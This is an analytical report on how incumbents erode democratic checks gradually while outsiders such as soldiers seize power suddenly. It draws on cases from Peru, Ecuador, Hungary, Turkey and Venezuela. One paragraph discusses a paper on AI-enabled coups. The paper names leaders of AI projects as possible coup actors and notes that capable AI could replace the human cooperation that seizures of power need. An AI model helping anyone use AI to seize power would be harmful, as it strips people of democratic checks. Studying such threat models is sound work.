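# Why Incumbents Tend to Take Power Gradually and Outsiders Suddenly

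## The claim and the terms it depends on

Attempts to take over a state from within tend to follow one of two patterns. In a military coup, officers remove the head of government within hours and announce it on television. In the slower pattern, an elected leader stays in office and over several years rewrites the rules for courts, elections and the press until rivals have little chance of winning. Scholars studied coups first and in more detail, but since the 1990s elected leaders have ended democracies far more often than soldiers have. The Yale political scientist Milan Svolik found this in *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019) by sorting the cases in which the monitoring group Freedom House downgraded a country.

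The claim is that a person's position largely determines whether they take power gradually or suddenly. A sitting head of government can use the lawful powers of the office to weaken rival institutions one at a time, while soldiers, rebels and private actors lack those powers and have to seize power all at once.

The claim that incumbents tend to take power gradually and outsiders suddenly sounds close to a truism, and careless definitions would make it one. If "coup" means something fast that soldiers do, and "backsliding" means something slow that presidents do, no case could count against the claim.

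### Who acts, how fast, and whether lawfully

An incumbent is someone who already holds the top executive office of a body, normally a state. Everyone else is an outsider, including senior members of the government such as generals and ministers. Scholars draw this line in different places. Under Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's widely used definition, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, the people who carry out coups are elites within the existing power structure, which makes a rebellious general an insider. *Global Challenges to Democracy* groups militaries with insurgents as challengers from outside the democratic order. For the claim in this report, all that matters is whether the person holds the top office of the body in question, so a company's chief executive is an incumbent inside the company and an outsider to the state.

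A legal lever is a power that someone lawfully holds through a position and can use to gain more power, such as the power to appoint judges. Checks are the institutions that can limit or remove the executive, such as courts, legislatures, elections and a free press. An incremental strategy gains power through many small steps over months or years, and an abrupt strategy gains it in a single move over hours or days. These durations include only the open moves, not the planning, so the Thai army's coup in September 2006 was abrupt even though rumours of it had circulated for weeks.

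People easily confuse lawfulness with pace. A step is lawful if it follows the procedure in force, whatever its purpose. Slow steps can be illegal, as when a president quietly bribes legislators one after another, and a lawful step can be very quick.

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) gives the definitions that most later writers start from. She defines coups as illegal attempts by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. This definition doesn't include speed, though she plainly thinks of coups as fast. In a self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution in order to "amass power in one swift sweep". In executive aggrandizement, which is slower, elected executives stay in office and weaken the checks on their power one by one through legal channels. Its defining feature is that each change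 comes from some sort of vote or from the legal decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

Two Andean presidents who got rid of their legislatures illustrate the difference between the last two. In April 1992, Alberto Fujimori of Peru declared Congress dissolved on television, which the constitution did not allow him to do. In 2007, Rafael Correa of Ecuador asked voters for an assembly to write a new constitution. After 82 percent approved, he persuaded the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess. Bermeo counts Fujimori's act as a self-coup and Correa's as part of an aggrandizement, because Correa had the backing of a referendum and an elected assembly.

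### One phrase, several meanings

Bermeo also calls the self-coup an "executive coup", but Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, uses that phrase for a drawn-out process. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he describes a head of state who packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to centralise power, until at some point observers conclude that the old legal order has gone. His best example is Venezuela. When the interviewer asked whether this was the same as a self-coup or autogolpe, Davidson said it was. On Bermeo's definitions, this process is nearly the opposite of a self-coup, and she likens Venezuela's Hugo Chávez to the leaders she lists under aggrandizement. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has a third usage, in which backsliding is the gradual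 removal of checks and an executive coup is what it leads to in extreme cases.

Svolik uses "executive takeover" for any subversion of democracy by its elected incumbent, whatever its pace. He writes that takeovers "tend to proceed gradually", which would be an empty remark if they were gradual by definition. His earlier article, *Which Democracies Will Last* (Svolik 2014), also distinguishes military coups from incumbent takeovers by who carries them out. The dataset article *Incumbent takeovers* has both "autogolpe" and "self-coup" among its keywords and estimates how long each takeover took. This suits a test of the claim, which should sort cases by actor and then measure their speed.

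Ordinary speakers use "coup" even more loosely. The political scientist Amy Erica Smith made a table of the irregular ways presidents lose or extend power and observed that citizens call the events in every cell "coups", including constitutional ones.

The simplest remedy is to drop "executive coup." "Self-coup" can keep Bermeo's sense of a sudden, unlawful takeover, "executive aggrandizement" can refer to a slow, legal one, and "executive takeover" can cover both. When a long erosion ends in one dramatic act, such as the closing of a weakened parliament, it is better to describe the gradual and abrupt phases separately than to argue over a single label.

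### All four combinations occur

With position and pace defined independently, any combination of them is possible in principle. History has an example of each.

| | Incremental | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, after his party's election victory of 2002 | Alberto Fujimori in Peru, April 1992 |
| Outsider | The Gupta business family in South Africa, during Jacob Zuma's presidency (2009–2018) | Army officers in Thailand, September 2006 |

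Erdoğan and the Thai officers both fit the claim. Erdoğan's government changed the penal code, the media laws and the system for appointing judges in separate measures over a decade, passing one package by referendum. The Thai officers waited until Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra was at the United Nations in New York. According to the account that opens Ulfelder's *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation* (2010), they then declared martial law and announced on television that the constitution no longer applied and that the cabinet, the whole legislature and the country's highest constitutional judges had lost their posts. Ulfelder notes that when unelected people usurp power, the act is usually plain to see, while the "creeping coups" of incumbents are harder to observe, partly because incumbents have both a motive and an opportunity to hide what they are doing.

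The other two cells hold the exceptions. Fujimori already held office but acted suddenly. The Guptas held no office but gradually gained influence over ministerial appointments and state companies, according to a later judicial inquiry. This is state capture, in which private interests gain lasting control over government decisions without governing. The Guptas had less power than the Thai officers, since Zuma remained president and could in principle have turned them away. If taking power means only controlling the office itself, that cell contains far fewer cases.

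One example in each cell of the table shows that a combination can happen, but not how often. Some events also fit the table but not Bermeo's definitions of self-coup and aggrandizement. Ulfelder writes that Kenya's elected government dismantled democracy in December 2007, apparently by rigging the count to keep President Mwai Kibaki in office. An incumbent acted quickly and unlawfully, but nobody suspended the constitution, and Bermeo puts blatant election-day fraud in a separate category.

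### The argument in four premises

The case for the claim rests on four premises.

1. Office brings legal levers.
2. Small lawful steps meet little united resistance.
3. People without the office have no lawful step towards control of the state, and a half-finished attempt exposes them.
4. People who seek power choose the route most likely to succeed.

Incumbents can use their legal powers to take control gradually, and because gradual moves meet weak resistance, this is safer for them than a sudden move that everyone can see. Outsiders lack those powers, so their best chance is to finish before anyone can respond. Assuming that both choose the method with the best odds, incumbents will tend to move gradually and outsiders suddenly. If any of the four assumptions fails in a particular country, the prediction for that country is weaker.

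Office alone often gives an incumbent too few levers of power. Svolik points out that in most cases the incumbent also needs enough electoral strength to control another branch, typically the legislature, whose complicity is usually essential for abolishing term limits or subjugating the judiciary. A president who faces a hostile legislature therefore has far fewer levers, and there is less reason, on this argument, to expect that president to be patient.

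Bermeo argues that new district boundaries or voter-registration rules may seem too arcane to bring crowds into the street, while the government can dismiss the judges and journalists who do object as special interests. Piecemeal changes "may thus provoke only fragmented resistance". But she also observes that aggrandizement happens where a majority already supports the leader and the opposition is already weak, so a divided opposition might have lost to a sudden move as well. The advantage of small steps also fades, according to *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown*, which compares the behaviour of oppositions in countries such as Turkey, Venezuela and Ecuador and argues that uncertainty makes opponents cautious at first, but their reasons for moderation weaken over time.

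The premise about outsiders holds even though anybody may stand for election, because an outsider who wins becomes an incumbent and so moves from one row of the table to the other. Chávez is the clearest example, since he tried the abrupt method as an outsider and used the gradual one in office. He led two failed coups in 1992, according to LitCharts' *How Democracies Die*, a study guide to the book by Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt. He became president in 1999 and from then on dismantled Venezuela's checks on power over many years. This is a single case, and he may have learned from the failed coups, but it comes closer to holding the person constant than most comparisons can.

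Legislators complicate the premise because they do not hold the top office, yet in many countries they can lawfully remove the person who does. Smith notes that legislatures often remove presidents but then fail to keep their preferred replacement in power for more than a few months or years. If she is right, the premise needs softening, because some outsiders do have a lawful step, though it works well for removing a leader and poorly for gaining lasting control. The other half of the premise, about exposure, concerns outsiders who use force. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that coup-makers have to convince the rest of the military that the coup has already succeeded. They cannot do this if the coup is visibly incomplete.

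As for choice, Bermeo treats current forms of backsliding as "rational responses to local and international incentives". Illegally ousting an elected government now leads to aid sanctions, which makes open illegality expensive. Domestic history also shapes these incentives. Correa's three elected predecessors had all been driven from office early, and she reads his measures partly as self-defence. The premise doesn't specify what the person is trying to achieve. Bermeo thinks rapid and radical change across many institutions leads to plainly authoritarian regimes, whereas gradual change across fewer institutions more often leads to ambiguous or hybrid ones. An incumbent who wants complete control soon might therefore attempt a sudden move, even knowing that a gradual one is safer. People also misjudge their chances, so the premise has to refer to what the person believes is most likely to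 succeed.

### A strong and a weak reading

On a strong reading, the claim means that incumbents always take power gradually and outsiders always take it suddenly, so a single clear exception refutes it. Fujimori is such an exception because he was an incumbent who took power suddenly.

On the weak reading, a person's position makes one pace of taking power easier or safer than the other. The difference depends on factors such as the risk of failure, the punishment for it, and the number of people whose help or silence the attempt requires. Incumbents should then mostly move in steps and outsiders mostly strike at once, but circumstances that change these factors may lead a person to do otherwise. This version is far easier to believe, but it is also harder to disprove, since a defender can explain any awkward case by saying that the circumstances must have been unusual.

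The weak reading allows exceptions but can still be tested, because the exceptions ought to occur where the premises fail. Incumbents who act suddenly should tend to be those who can no longer get their way through their office, for example because the legislature is hostile or the courts are about to rule against them. Outsiders who move slowly should tend to have found some foothold that is lawful or at least easy to deny. If sudden incumbents turned out to have had obedient legislatures and plenty of time, that would count against the weak reading as well.

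A leader's position as incumbent or outsider cannot explain why self-coups declined. Bermeo records that they were fairly common during the Cold War and the decade after it, then became rare among democracies, even though presidents held the same office throughout. Something else must have made the sudden move less attractive, perhaps the sanctions, or made the gradual one more attractive. This is compatible with the weak reading, but it means that position is one of several influences on pace, and that the balance between sudden and gradual takeovers can shift again.

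Advanced AI might change this pattern. "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 Forethought paper, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, the organisations that build the most capable systems, as the likeliest to attempt such a coup. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond anything available when the paper was written. Only the head of state is an incumbent in the sense used above. Military officials and AI project leaders are outsiders, although a project leader has an incumbent's authority over the organisation that makes the technology. If the old pattern holds, people guarding against these coups should expect different warning signs from each of the three groups. The paper's central concern gives a reason to doubt that the pattern will hold unchanged. Even dictators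 now rely on other people to maintain their power, but sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation both routes have so far required.

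## The legal powers an incumbent can use to gain more power

The first premise is that office gives an incumbent legal ways to gain more power. Six recur in accounts of elected leaders who dismantled democracies: appointments and dismissals, a legislative majority, referendums and constituent assemblies, decrees and emergency powers, selective enforcement of the law, and control over contracts and licences. They weaken different checks and have different prerequisites, and an incumbent may have some of them without the others.

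### The six levers

An incumbent who can appoint and dismiss officials can choose who runs the courts, the prosecution service, the tax authority and the election commission, which weakens bodies that are supposed to act independently of the government. The usual obstacle is that the posts are already filled. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the constitutional scholar Kim Lane Scheppele describes how Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, created vacancies by lowering the retirement age for judges. Because the oldest judges tended to run the courts, this opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. Orbán also lengthened the terms of his appointees to public institutions so that they would outlast an ordinary government. To use this power, an incumbent needs vacancies, or a way to create them, and appointment rules that give neither the opposition nor the judges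 a veto.

A legislative majority is an incumbent's most useful legal power, because the incumbent can use it to gain most of the others. It lets the incumbent rewrite the rules for courts, broadcasters, elections and the legislature itself. Orbán's majority changed parliamentary procedure so that opposition members could not speak on the floor or propose amendments to government bills. The legislature is the first check on the incumbent to fail, and the courts often follow. The incumbent needs a disciplined party, because coalition partners may refuse their support in the most important votes. Changing the constitution also usually takes more than a simple majority.

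Popular presidents who lack that majority can use referendums and constituent assemblies to bypass the legislature. An assembly elected to write a new constitution can also take over the legislature's work while it sits. When Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, his party and its allies had about a third of the seats in the legislature. He called a referendum on electing an assembly, and the rules he designed for that election gave his side 95 percent of the assembly's seats for 60 percent of the vote, according to Scheppele. A president needs popular support to do this, and may also need a court's consent at the start. According to Riedl, McCoy and colleagues in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, neither Venezuela's constitution nor Ecuador's provided for such an assembly, so both presidents needed their supreme courts to let the vote go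 ahead. Voters can also refuse, as Venezuelans did in 2007 when they rejected Chávez's proposal for unlimited presidential re-election. He had left mayors and governors out of it, so his own local leaders had little reason to bring out their supporters. Two years later he included them and won.

Decrees let the executive make rules without the legislature, and emergency powers suspend ordinary limits during a crisis. The incumbent needs either a constitution that grants these powers or a legislature willing to hand them over, as legislatures dominated by the leader's party did in Hungary, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Of the legal powers an incumbent can use, these fit the claim about gradual incumbents least well, because an emergency can remove many checks at once. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2017) distinguishes slow "constitutional retrogression" from "authoritarian reversion", a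 rapid and complete collapse, and attributes most rapid collapses to military coups or the use of emergency powers. Incumbents can therefore have lawful means to take power suddenly as well as gradually. Scheppele observes that the leaders she studies avoid declaring emergencies as a first resort, because the public has learned from Hitler's rise to see them as a warning sign. This gives incumbents a reason to move gradually even when they have the power to act quickly.

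Selective enforcement needs no new law. Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) opens with a line attributed to a former Peruvian president, Óscar Benavides: "For my friends, everything. For my enemies, the law." Varol, a law professor, describes politicians who sue journalists for libel where their predecessors would have jailed them, who prosecute opponents for ordinary crimes, and who use surveillance laws passed against terrorism or organised crime to collect compromising material. The law may have been written by an earlier government. India's ruling party, the BJP, for example, has regularly used an anti-defection law that dates from 1985. Selective enforcement harms the press, opposition parties and civic groups. The incumbent needs obedient prosecutors, inspectors and tax officials, and libel suits also require judges who will find for the government, so the method works better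 once the incumbent has made appointments to these posts.

A government can use contracts and licences to threaten people's livelihoods. It can withhold state advertising from a critical newspaper until the owner sells to a friend of the ruling party, or warn a construction firm that owning a television station puts its public contracts at risk. Bermeo describes the second kind of pressure in Turkey, where holding companies that depend on the state own many of the media outlets. Scheppele argues that such pressure is hard to fight, because most courts recognise no right to a job, a social benefit or a business free of inspections. The pressure is strongest where the state is a big customer and media owners have other businesses to protect.

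### How the levers combine

Riedl and colleagues compared 15 countries where democracy had declined this century and sorted them by the route the decline first took. Three of the four routes concentrate power in the executive. The fourth, elite collusion, spreads power among party leaders, though it can make it easier for a president to become dominant later.

| Route | Circumstances in which it occurs | Countries |
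|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | The leader's disciplined party or coalition controls the legislature | Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia, Turkey |
| Plebiscitary override | The leader is popular but lacks a legislative majority | Ecuador, Venezuela |
| Executive power grab | The leader generally has neither a majority nor enough support to win a constitutional referendum | Brazil, Malawi, Tunisia |
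| Elite collusion | No party can govern alone, so rivals share offices and spoils | Benin, Guatemala, Indonesia, Nicaragua |

The routes use much the same powers in a different order. Legislative capture starts with a majority, which the leader uses to fill the courts, regulate the media and restrict civic groups. Plebiscitary override starts with a referendum, which the leader uses to obtain a friendly legislature, and then proceeds much like legislative capture. An executive power grab starts with whatever the leader can do alone, such as appointing loyalists, issuing decrees and using inspectors and police selectively. It may be gradual, or it may be a self-coup like President Kais Saied's in Tunisia in 2021. Saied too later used a referendum, to approve a new constitution.

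Daniel Ortega gained control of Nicaragua's institutions in stages. He split his conservative opponents by making a deal with some of them, and won the presidency in 2006 with 38 percent of the vote. At first he controlled little beyond the presidency. The Supreme Court then removed presidential term limits, which allowed him to run again in 2011. He won that election with a legislative supermajority, which he used to bring the remaining institutions under his control.

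The table does not show how common each route is worldwide, because Riedl and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate different routes and regions. They took five countries that had recovered at least partly, five that had declined without becoming authoritarian and five that had become authoritarian. They do regard legislative capture as the typical route. Their explanation of why leaders choose a given route is more useful here than the counts, because it depends on the strength of the leader's party, the strength of the opposition and the condition of the checks on power, all of which vary among people who hold the same office.

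### Ecuador, 2006 to 2017

Rafael Correa won Ecuador's presidency in 2006 although his party held no seats in the legislature. In 2007, 82 percent of voters backed a constituent assembly, and his supporters then won a supermajority in it. With Congress in recess, the assembly made the country's laws. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved the constitution it had written. Correa warned, in a remark Bermeo quotes, that he and his supporters "had won the elections, but not power". The measures that followed brought the rest of the state under his influence.

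New rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats hurt the established parties, which corruption and poor performance had already discredited. Correa moved powers back to the central government, which weakened the conservative opposition in the city of Guayaquil. In 2011 he held a referendum on a bundle of questions and won more control over the judiciary. His government barred banks and their shareholders from owning media outlets, made journalists legally liable for information that was not "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized", and gained the power to dissolve citizens' organisations that it judged to be disturbing the public peace.

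By 2013 Correa's party, Alianza País, had 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, and its strongest competitor had less than 9 percent. The 2008 constitution allowed a two-thirds majority to make full amendments, and in December 2015 the legislature used this power to abolish presidential term limits without a referendum. Correa had relied on his popularity at first, but after eight years he could change the constitution without it. Riedl and colleagues suspect that protests had made him wary of asking the voters this time.

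It is hard to say how much of the 73 percent Correa owed to the new rules. Poverty and inequality fell at an unprecedented rate under him, and he averaged almost 56 percent of the vote over three presidential elections, so he might have had a comfortable majority under the old rules too.

Correa did not run in 2017, after a long series of protests by indigenous groups and labour unions. His party's candidate was Lenín Moreno, his former vice president, who won and then turned against him. Moreno used a referendum, as Correa had before him, to bring back term limits and undo much of Correa's work. He also opened corruption investigations into Correa.

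### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Orbán was first prime minister from 1998 to 2002, at the head of a coalition. Scheppele writes that his autocratic tendencies were visible even then, but that the other centre-right parties in the coalition did not support his more radical initiatives. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. This let them amend the constitution, which required only a single two-thirds vote in Hungary's one-chamber parliament. The two terms differed largely because of his two-thirds majority, although eight years in opposition may also have changed his plans.

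In the term that began in 2010, Orbán's majority adopted a new constitution, which no other party supported, and thousands of pages of new laws. It used the early laws to attack the independence of the judiciary, the media, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority and the election commission. The Constitutional Court resisted for three years. Orbán added judges of his choosing to it and at the same time let individuals bring complaints to it, so that critics could not easily tell whether the extra judges were there to control the court or to handle its extra work. The government also redrew the electoral districts and rewrote the election rules. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote than in 2010.

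Those arrangements helped Orbán's opponent in April 2026. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had broken with Orbán two years earlier, led his Tisza party to 53.6 percent of the vote against 37.8 percent for Fidesz with nearly all ballots counted, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. The electoral system, which OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) describes as rewarding the winning party, gave Tisza a preliminary 138 of 199 seats. The total later rose to 141, according to a photo caption in n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Tisza won about 71 percent of the seats with roughly the same share of the vote as Fidesz had in 2010. As Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) noted on election night, Magyar inherited the power to amend the constitution that Orbán had rewritten to consolidate his own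 position.

Magyar used it within three months. On 13 July 2026, parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Its main purpose was to remove President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee. It also limited members of parliament to 12 years and restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which would force out four of the 15, including the court's president. In August, Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, described Magyar as dismantling Orbán's system with its own methods and driving Orbán loyalists, up to the president, out of office.

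Hungary's 2026 election shows that a takeover by legal means can remain reversible for a long time. Scheppele had estimated that the pretence of democratic government disappears a bit more than a decade after such reforms begin. In the sixteenth year of Hungary's reforms, the incumbent lost an election and conceded the same night. Riedl and colleagues had already explained that leaders who rule through a captured legislature draw their authority from elections and so have to keep holding them. The Hungarian opposition had won Budapest in 2019, and Tisza had done well in the 2024 European election, so winning power through elections had never become completely impossible.

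Hungary is weaker evidence that an ordinary defeat would have been enough. Orbán's appointees held the presidency and seats on the Constitutional Court, and the president could refer bills to the court. András Baka, a former chief justice whose term Orbán's majority cut short in 2011, says that Orbán appointed officials like Sulyok so that the system would survive an election defeat, according to Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*. A winner with 55 percent of the seats could not have amended the constitution to remove them. The winner's bonus helped Fidesz only while it was the largest party, but the appointments would also have protected it in opposition if Tisza had won by less.

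For the next stage, Magyar has promised a referendum on an entirely new constitution, and his government is preparing a bill on how to draft it, according to Origo's *Magyar Péter több fontos bejelentést tett a kormányülés előtt* (2026). A Hungarian referendum is valid only if at least half of all eligible voters cast valid votes. *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), an article in the Fidesz-leaning newspaper Magyar Nemzet, puts this at a little over 4 million people, compared with the 3.3 million votes Tisza won in April. If the opposition parties tell their supporters to stay at home, the referendum could fail even though the government holds 71 percent of the seats.

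### Lawful and legitimate

Scheppele calls the Hungarian method "autocratic legalism", a phrase the political scientist Javier Corrales first used to describe Chávez's Venezuela. She uses it to mean that elected leaders use their mandates to change laws and constitutions to pursue an illiberal agenda, one that removes limits on power and protections for minorities. Corrales meant the "use, abuse and non-use" of law, by which Chávez obtained new statutes, twisted the meaning of old ones and ignored those that stood in his way. Scheppele puts more emphasis on making new law.

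Varol's "stealth authoritarianism" overlaps with this but mainly concerns ordinary rules below the level of the constitution, on libel, voter registration, campaign finance and surveillance, of the kind that respected democracies also have. Incumbents use them to protect their position when open repression is not viable. Varol treats this as a set of practices rather than a type of regime, and finds examples in the United States as well. Because the individual rules look normal, observers who check for jailed journalists and stuffed ballot boxes will miss these practices. He also argues that stealth does less harm than open repression and can sometimes leave room for democracy to grow again, and Hungary's 2026 election is at least consistent with that.

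Both concepts depend on the difference between what is lawful and what is legitimate, which Scheppele explains by contrasting legalism with constitutionalism. Legalism requires only that lawmakers follow the procedure in force, while constitutionalism also sets standards for what the law does. Above all, the law must respect people's rights, keep public power under binding checks and leave voters able to replace their leaders. A law that lets the ruling party choose every election official may follow the procedure but fail to meet these standards.

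The second test is hard to apply because sound democracies differ so much. Britain, for example, has far less separation of powers than the United States. Leaders accused of dismantling democracy can therefore usually defend a rule by naming a respectable country that has it. Scheppele replies that they copy the rule but leave out whatever compensates for it elsewhere. American states draw district boundaries for partisan advantage, but they have to keep district populations nearly equal. Germany allows district populations to vary by up to 15 percent from the average, but distributes seats in proportion to each party's national support. A government that combined partisan boundaries with unequal districts, without either safeguard, could steal an election using two rules that both exist in good democracies.

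Magyar's July amendment is a difficult case for this test, because he used the same procedure as Orbán. Under Scheppele's standard, elected leaders may legitimately attack constitutional constraints only if supermajorities support the change over a sustained period and respect those who disagree. Tisza had won 53 percent of the vote and had governed for two months. The term limit for members of parliament will keep several prominent Fidesz politicians, including the leader of its parliamentary group, from standing at the next election. Human Rights Watch said that the amendment resembled measures from the Fidesz era. Baka defends it by arguing that a state with a functioning rule of law could not use such extraordinary measures, but that Orbán had turned Hungary into a captured state. He approves of the amendment only if it leads to a new constitutional order. Magyar had promised during the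 campaign to remove Sulyok.

The amendment restrains the new government by giving the Constitutional Court back the power to review budget laws. But according to Pro TV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*, it also reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority and ends the Fiscal Council's veto. These changes will make governing easier for any future government with a simple majority, including a Fidesz one, but they also remove protections that a minority could rely on. It will be clearer whether Magyar is restoring checks or replacing one party's control with another's once his government faces an election under its own rules.

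### Office as a stand-in for usable levers

Many heads of government have legal powers they can use to gain more power, but those powers vary widely. Jair Bolsonaro, who lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election, had no majority in the legislature and controlled neither judicial appointments nor the electoral authorities, which in Brazil belong to the judiciary. He relied instead on informal methods, such as placing military officers in the civil administration and telling voters that public institutions could not be trusted, and a broad coalition defeated him after one term. Brazil's federal structure also limited him, because state governors have their own budgets. When he refused to accept the result, many politicians in his own party had an incentive to accept it, because they had won state and congressional offices in the same elections.

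A large legislative majority does not guarantee that an incumbent can gain more power either. Indonesia's President Joko Widodo had a coalition with a supermajority in parliament, but its members wanted their own turn in power and upheld the two-term limit when he tried to stay longer. The Constitutional Court blocked his plan for one of his sons to run for office. When his allies in parliament tried to get around the ruling, protests led them to accept it. In Malawi, where the presidency dominates a fragmented legislature, the courts, a strong civil society and the army's refusal to cooperate stopped attempted power grabs.

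An official's title can also be a poor guide to his power. Hungary's president is the head of state, but the office is mostly ceremonial. As president, Sulyok could sign bills or refer them to the Constitutional Court, which gave him some power to obstruct the government but not to govern in its place, so the incumbent in the sense used here is the prime minister. Scheppele counts Poland's Jarosław Kaczyński among the legalistic autocrats, yet he was neither president nor prime minister when his party began its attack on the courts. He led the ruling party as a member of parliament, and its majority gave him influence over laws and appointments that many presidents lack. A strict reading of the definition makes him an outsider who moved gradually, but in practice he had an incumbent's powers.

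These differences affect any test of the claim. If usable legal powers allow a leader to take power gradually, then sorting leaders by whether they hold office puts Orbán in 1998 in the same group as Orbán in 2010, and Bolsonaro in the same group as Correa. This will usually make the link between holding office and pace look weaker than the link between usable legal powers and pace really is.

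## Why small lawful steps favour an incumbent

An incumbent with usable legal powers could still take power suddenly, for example by closing parliament with the army's backing. The argument's second premise is that small lawful steps meet little united resistance, which would make gradual action the better choice for most incumbents. Formal models, survey experiments and comparisons of countries all bear on this premise, and many of them involve Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

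### The choice between a self-coup and the lawful route

In 1996, as mayor of Istanbul, Erdoğan compared democracy to a bus ride, saying "once I reach my stop, I get off", according to *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018*. In *Riding the Democracy Train*, Cinar (2021) uses a similar image to ask how far an aspiring autocrat will ride before abandoning lawful politics. In Cinar's formal model, an elected incumbent can escape democratic limits either through a self-coup (also called an executive coup) or by legally subverting democracy from within.

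Leaders who keep the military's support can carry out a successful self-coup, but they prefer lawful means when they are very popular. Lawful means give them a guise of legality and, in Cinar's account, eventually more power than a self-coup would.

A comparison of expected gains, much cruder than Cinar's game, helps to show how the two conditions work together. Let p be the chance that a self-coup succeeds, G the power it would bring, and L the cost of failing, which for a president who has just broken the constitution may include prison. Let p′, G′ and L′ be the same quantities for the lawful route. The incumbent chooses the lawful route when

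p′G′ − (1 − p′)L′ > pG − (1 − p)L.

Military support raises p, while popularity raises p′ because the lawful route depends on winning elections, referendums and votes in parliament. If Cinar is right about the power each route brings, G′ is larger than G. L′ is usually smaller than L, since a leader who loses a lawful vote generally stays in office, as Chávez did in 2007.

An incumbent with the army's support but few voters would therefore lean towards a self-coup, while one with voters but not the army has only the lawful route. An incumbent with both could take either route and, on these assumptions, would still prefer the lawful one. This last case matters most for the claim that incumbents take power gradually, because the leader chooses to move slowly.

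Other models differ on the effect of popularity. Howell and Wolton (2018), in *The Politician's Province*, find that politicians seek broader and more secure authority as public support for their policy position grows, which is consistent with Cinar. But Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, lists populism and public support, along with corruption and a weak separation of powers, among the conditions that help a leader persuade public authorities to act together outside the constitution. Popularity may therefore also raise the chance of succeeding unlawfully. Whether it makes an incumbent more patient then depends on whether it raises that chance more than the chance of succeeding lawfully.

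### Turkey, 2002 to 2024

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) came to power in 2002 with much less legal power than Orbán had in 2010. Somer (2025), in *A Long Battle*, notes that with only 34.3 percent of the vote it won 66 percent of the seats, just short of the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. Parties below 10 percent of the vote received no seats, and one large centre-right party had won 9.5 percent. The president, the senior judges and the army could all obstruct the government, and the army had staged four coups.

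The party began modestly, appointing its supporters to state posts and gradually weakening parliament's oversight of the budget, while presenting itself as the party of democratic reform and EU membership. The president, a former Constitutional Court judge, vetoed many of its more controversial appointments.

In 2007 Turkey's governing party, the AKP, nominated its own Abdullah Gül to succeed President Ahmet Necdet Sezer instead of a compromise candidate. The opposition obstructed the vote in parliament, huge crowds attended "republican rallies", and the army published an ultimatum online. The government called this an attack on the will of the people and won a general election with 46.6 percent of the vote. Gül took office, giving the party a loyal president, and the government also won a referendum that changed the rules for electing presidents. The next year the chief public prosecutor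 asked the Constitutional Court to ban the party. The court fell one vote short of a ban and imposed a financial penalty instead.

The party then weakened the army and the judiciary, partly with the help of the Gülenists, followers of an Islamist network who held posts in the courts and police. Prosecutors put officers and secular intellectuals on trial, mainly on manipulated evidence, according to Somer. The government also arranged loans for friendly businesses to buy media companies and imposed politically motivated tax penalties on independent ones.

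Turkey's referendum of September 2010 is the best example of how a small lawful step can divide opponents. According to openDemocracy, the package introduced civilian trials for soldiers accused of violating the constitutional order and lifted the immunity of the leaders of the 1980 coup. Few democrats could object to those changes. The same package enlarged the Constitutional Court and the board that supervises judges and prosecutors, and changed how their members were appointed. The president would now name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges, according to Bermeo. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Turkey's last ten years* (2014) says the amendments expanded freedoms in general and notes that an EU progress report praised various aspects of them, but it considers the changes to the two judicial bodies the most important part. Voters had to accept or reject the whole package. Somer writes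 that it split the opposition into "alarmists" and "cautioners", and it passed easily.

The volume of legislation made scrutiny harder. Bermeo counts over 500 laws in two years. Somer describes growing use of "omnibus" bills, which combine unrelated measures in a single vote, and of accelerated procedures that left the opposition little time to respond. In 2014, by Bermeo's figures, more than 3,000 judges lost their posts. By then Erdoğan and the Gülenists had become enemies, after Gülenists in the judiciary and police exposed corruption among people close to him. He could therefore present the campaign against them as a defence of the state.

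Erdoğan's later steps were larger. After voters elected him president in 2014, he declared a "de facto presidential system", although the constitution still gave most executive power to the prime minister. When the AKP lost its majority in 2015, Erdoğan never gave the main opposition party, the CHP, a chance to form a government. He called a repeat election, which the AKP won amid terrorist attacks and renewed war with Kurdish separatists. After a failed military coup in July 2016, he governed under a state of emergency for two years. During that time he won the 2017 referendum that created a presidential system with few checks. The official result was 51.4 percent to 48.6. International observers reported an "unlevel playing field" and a change in the criteria for valid ballots. MERIP's *Turkey's Constitutional Coup* (2018) describes purges and the detention of members of parliament and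 constitutional judges, and calls the period a "fundamental break" in the country's politics.

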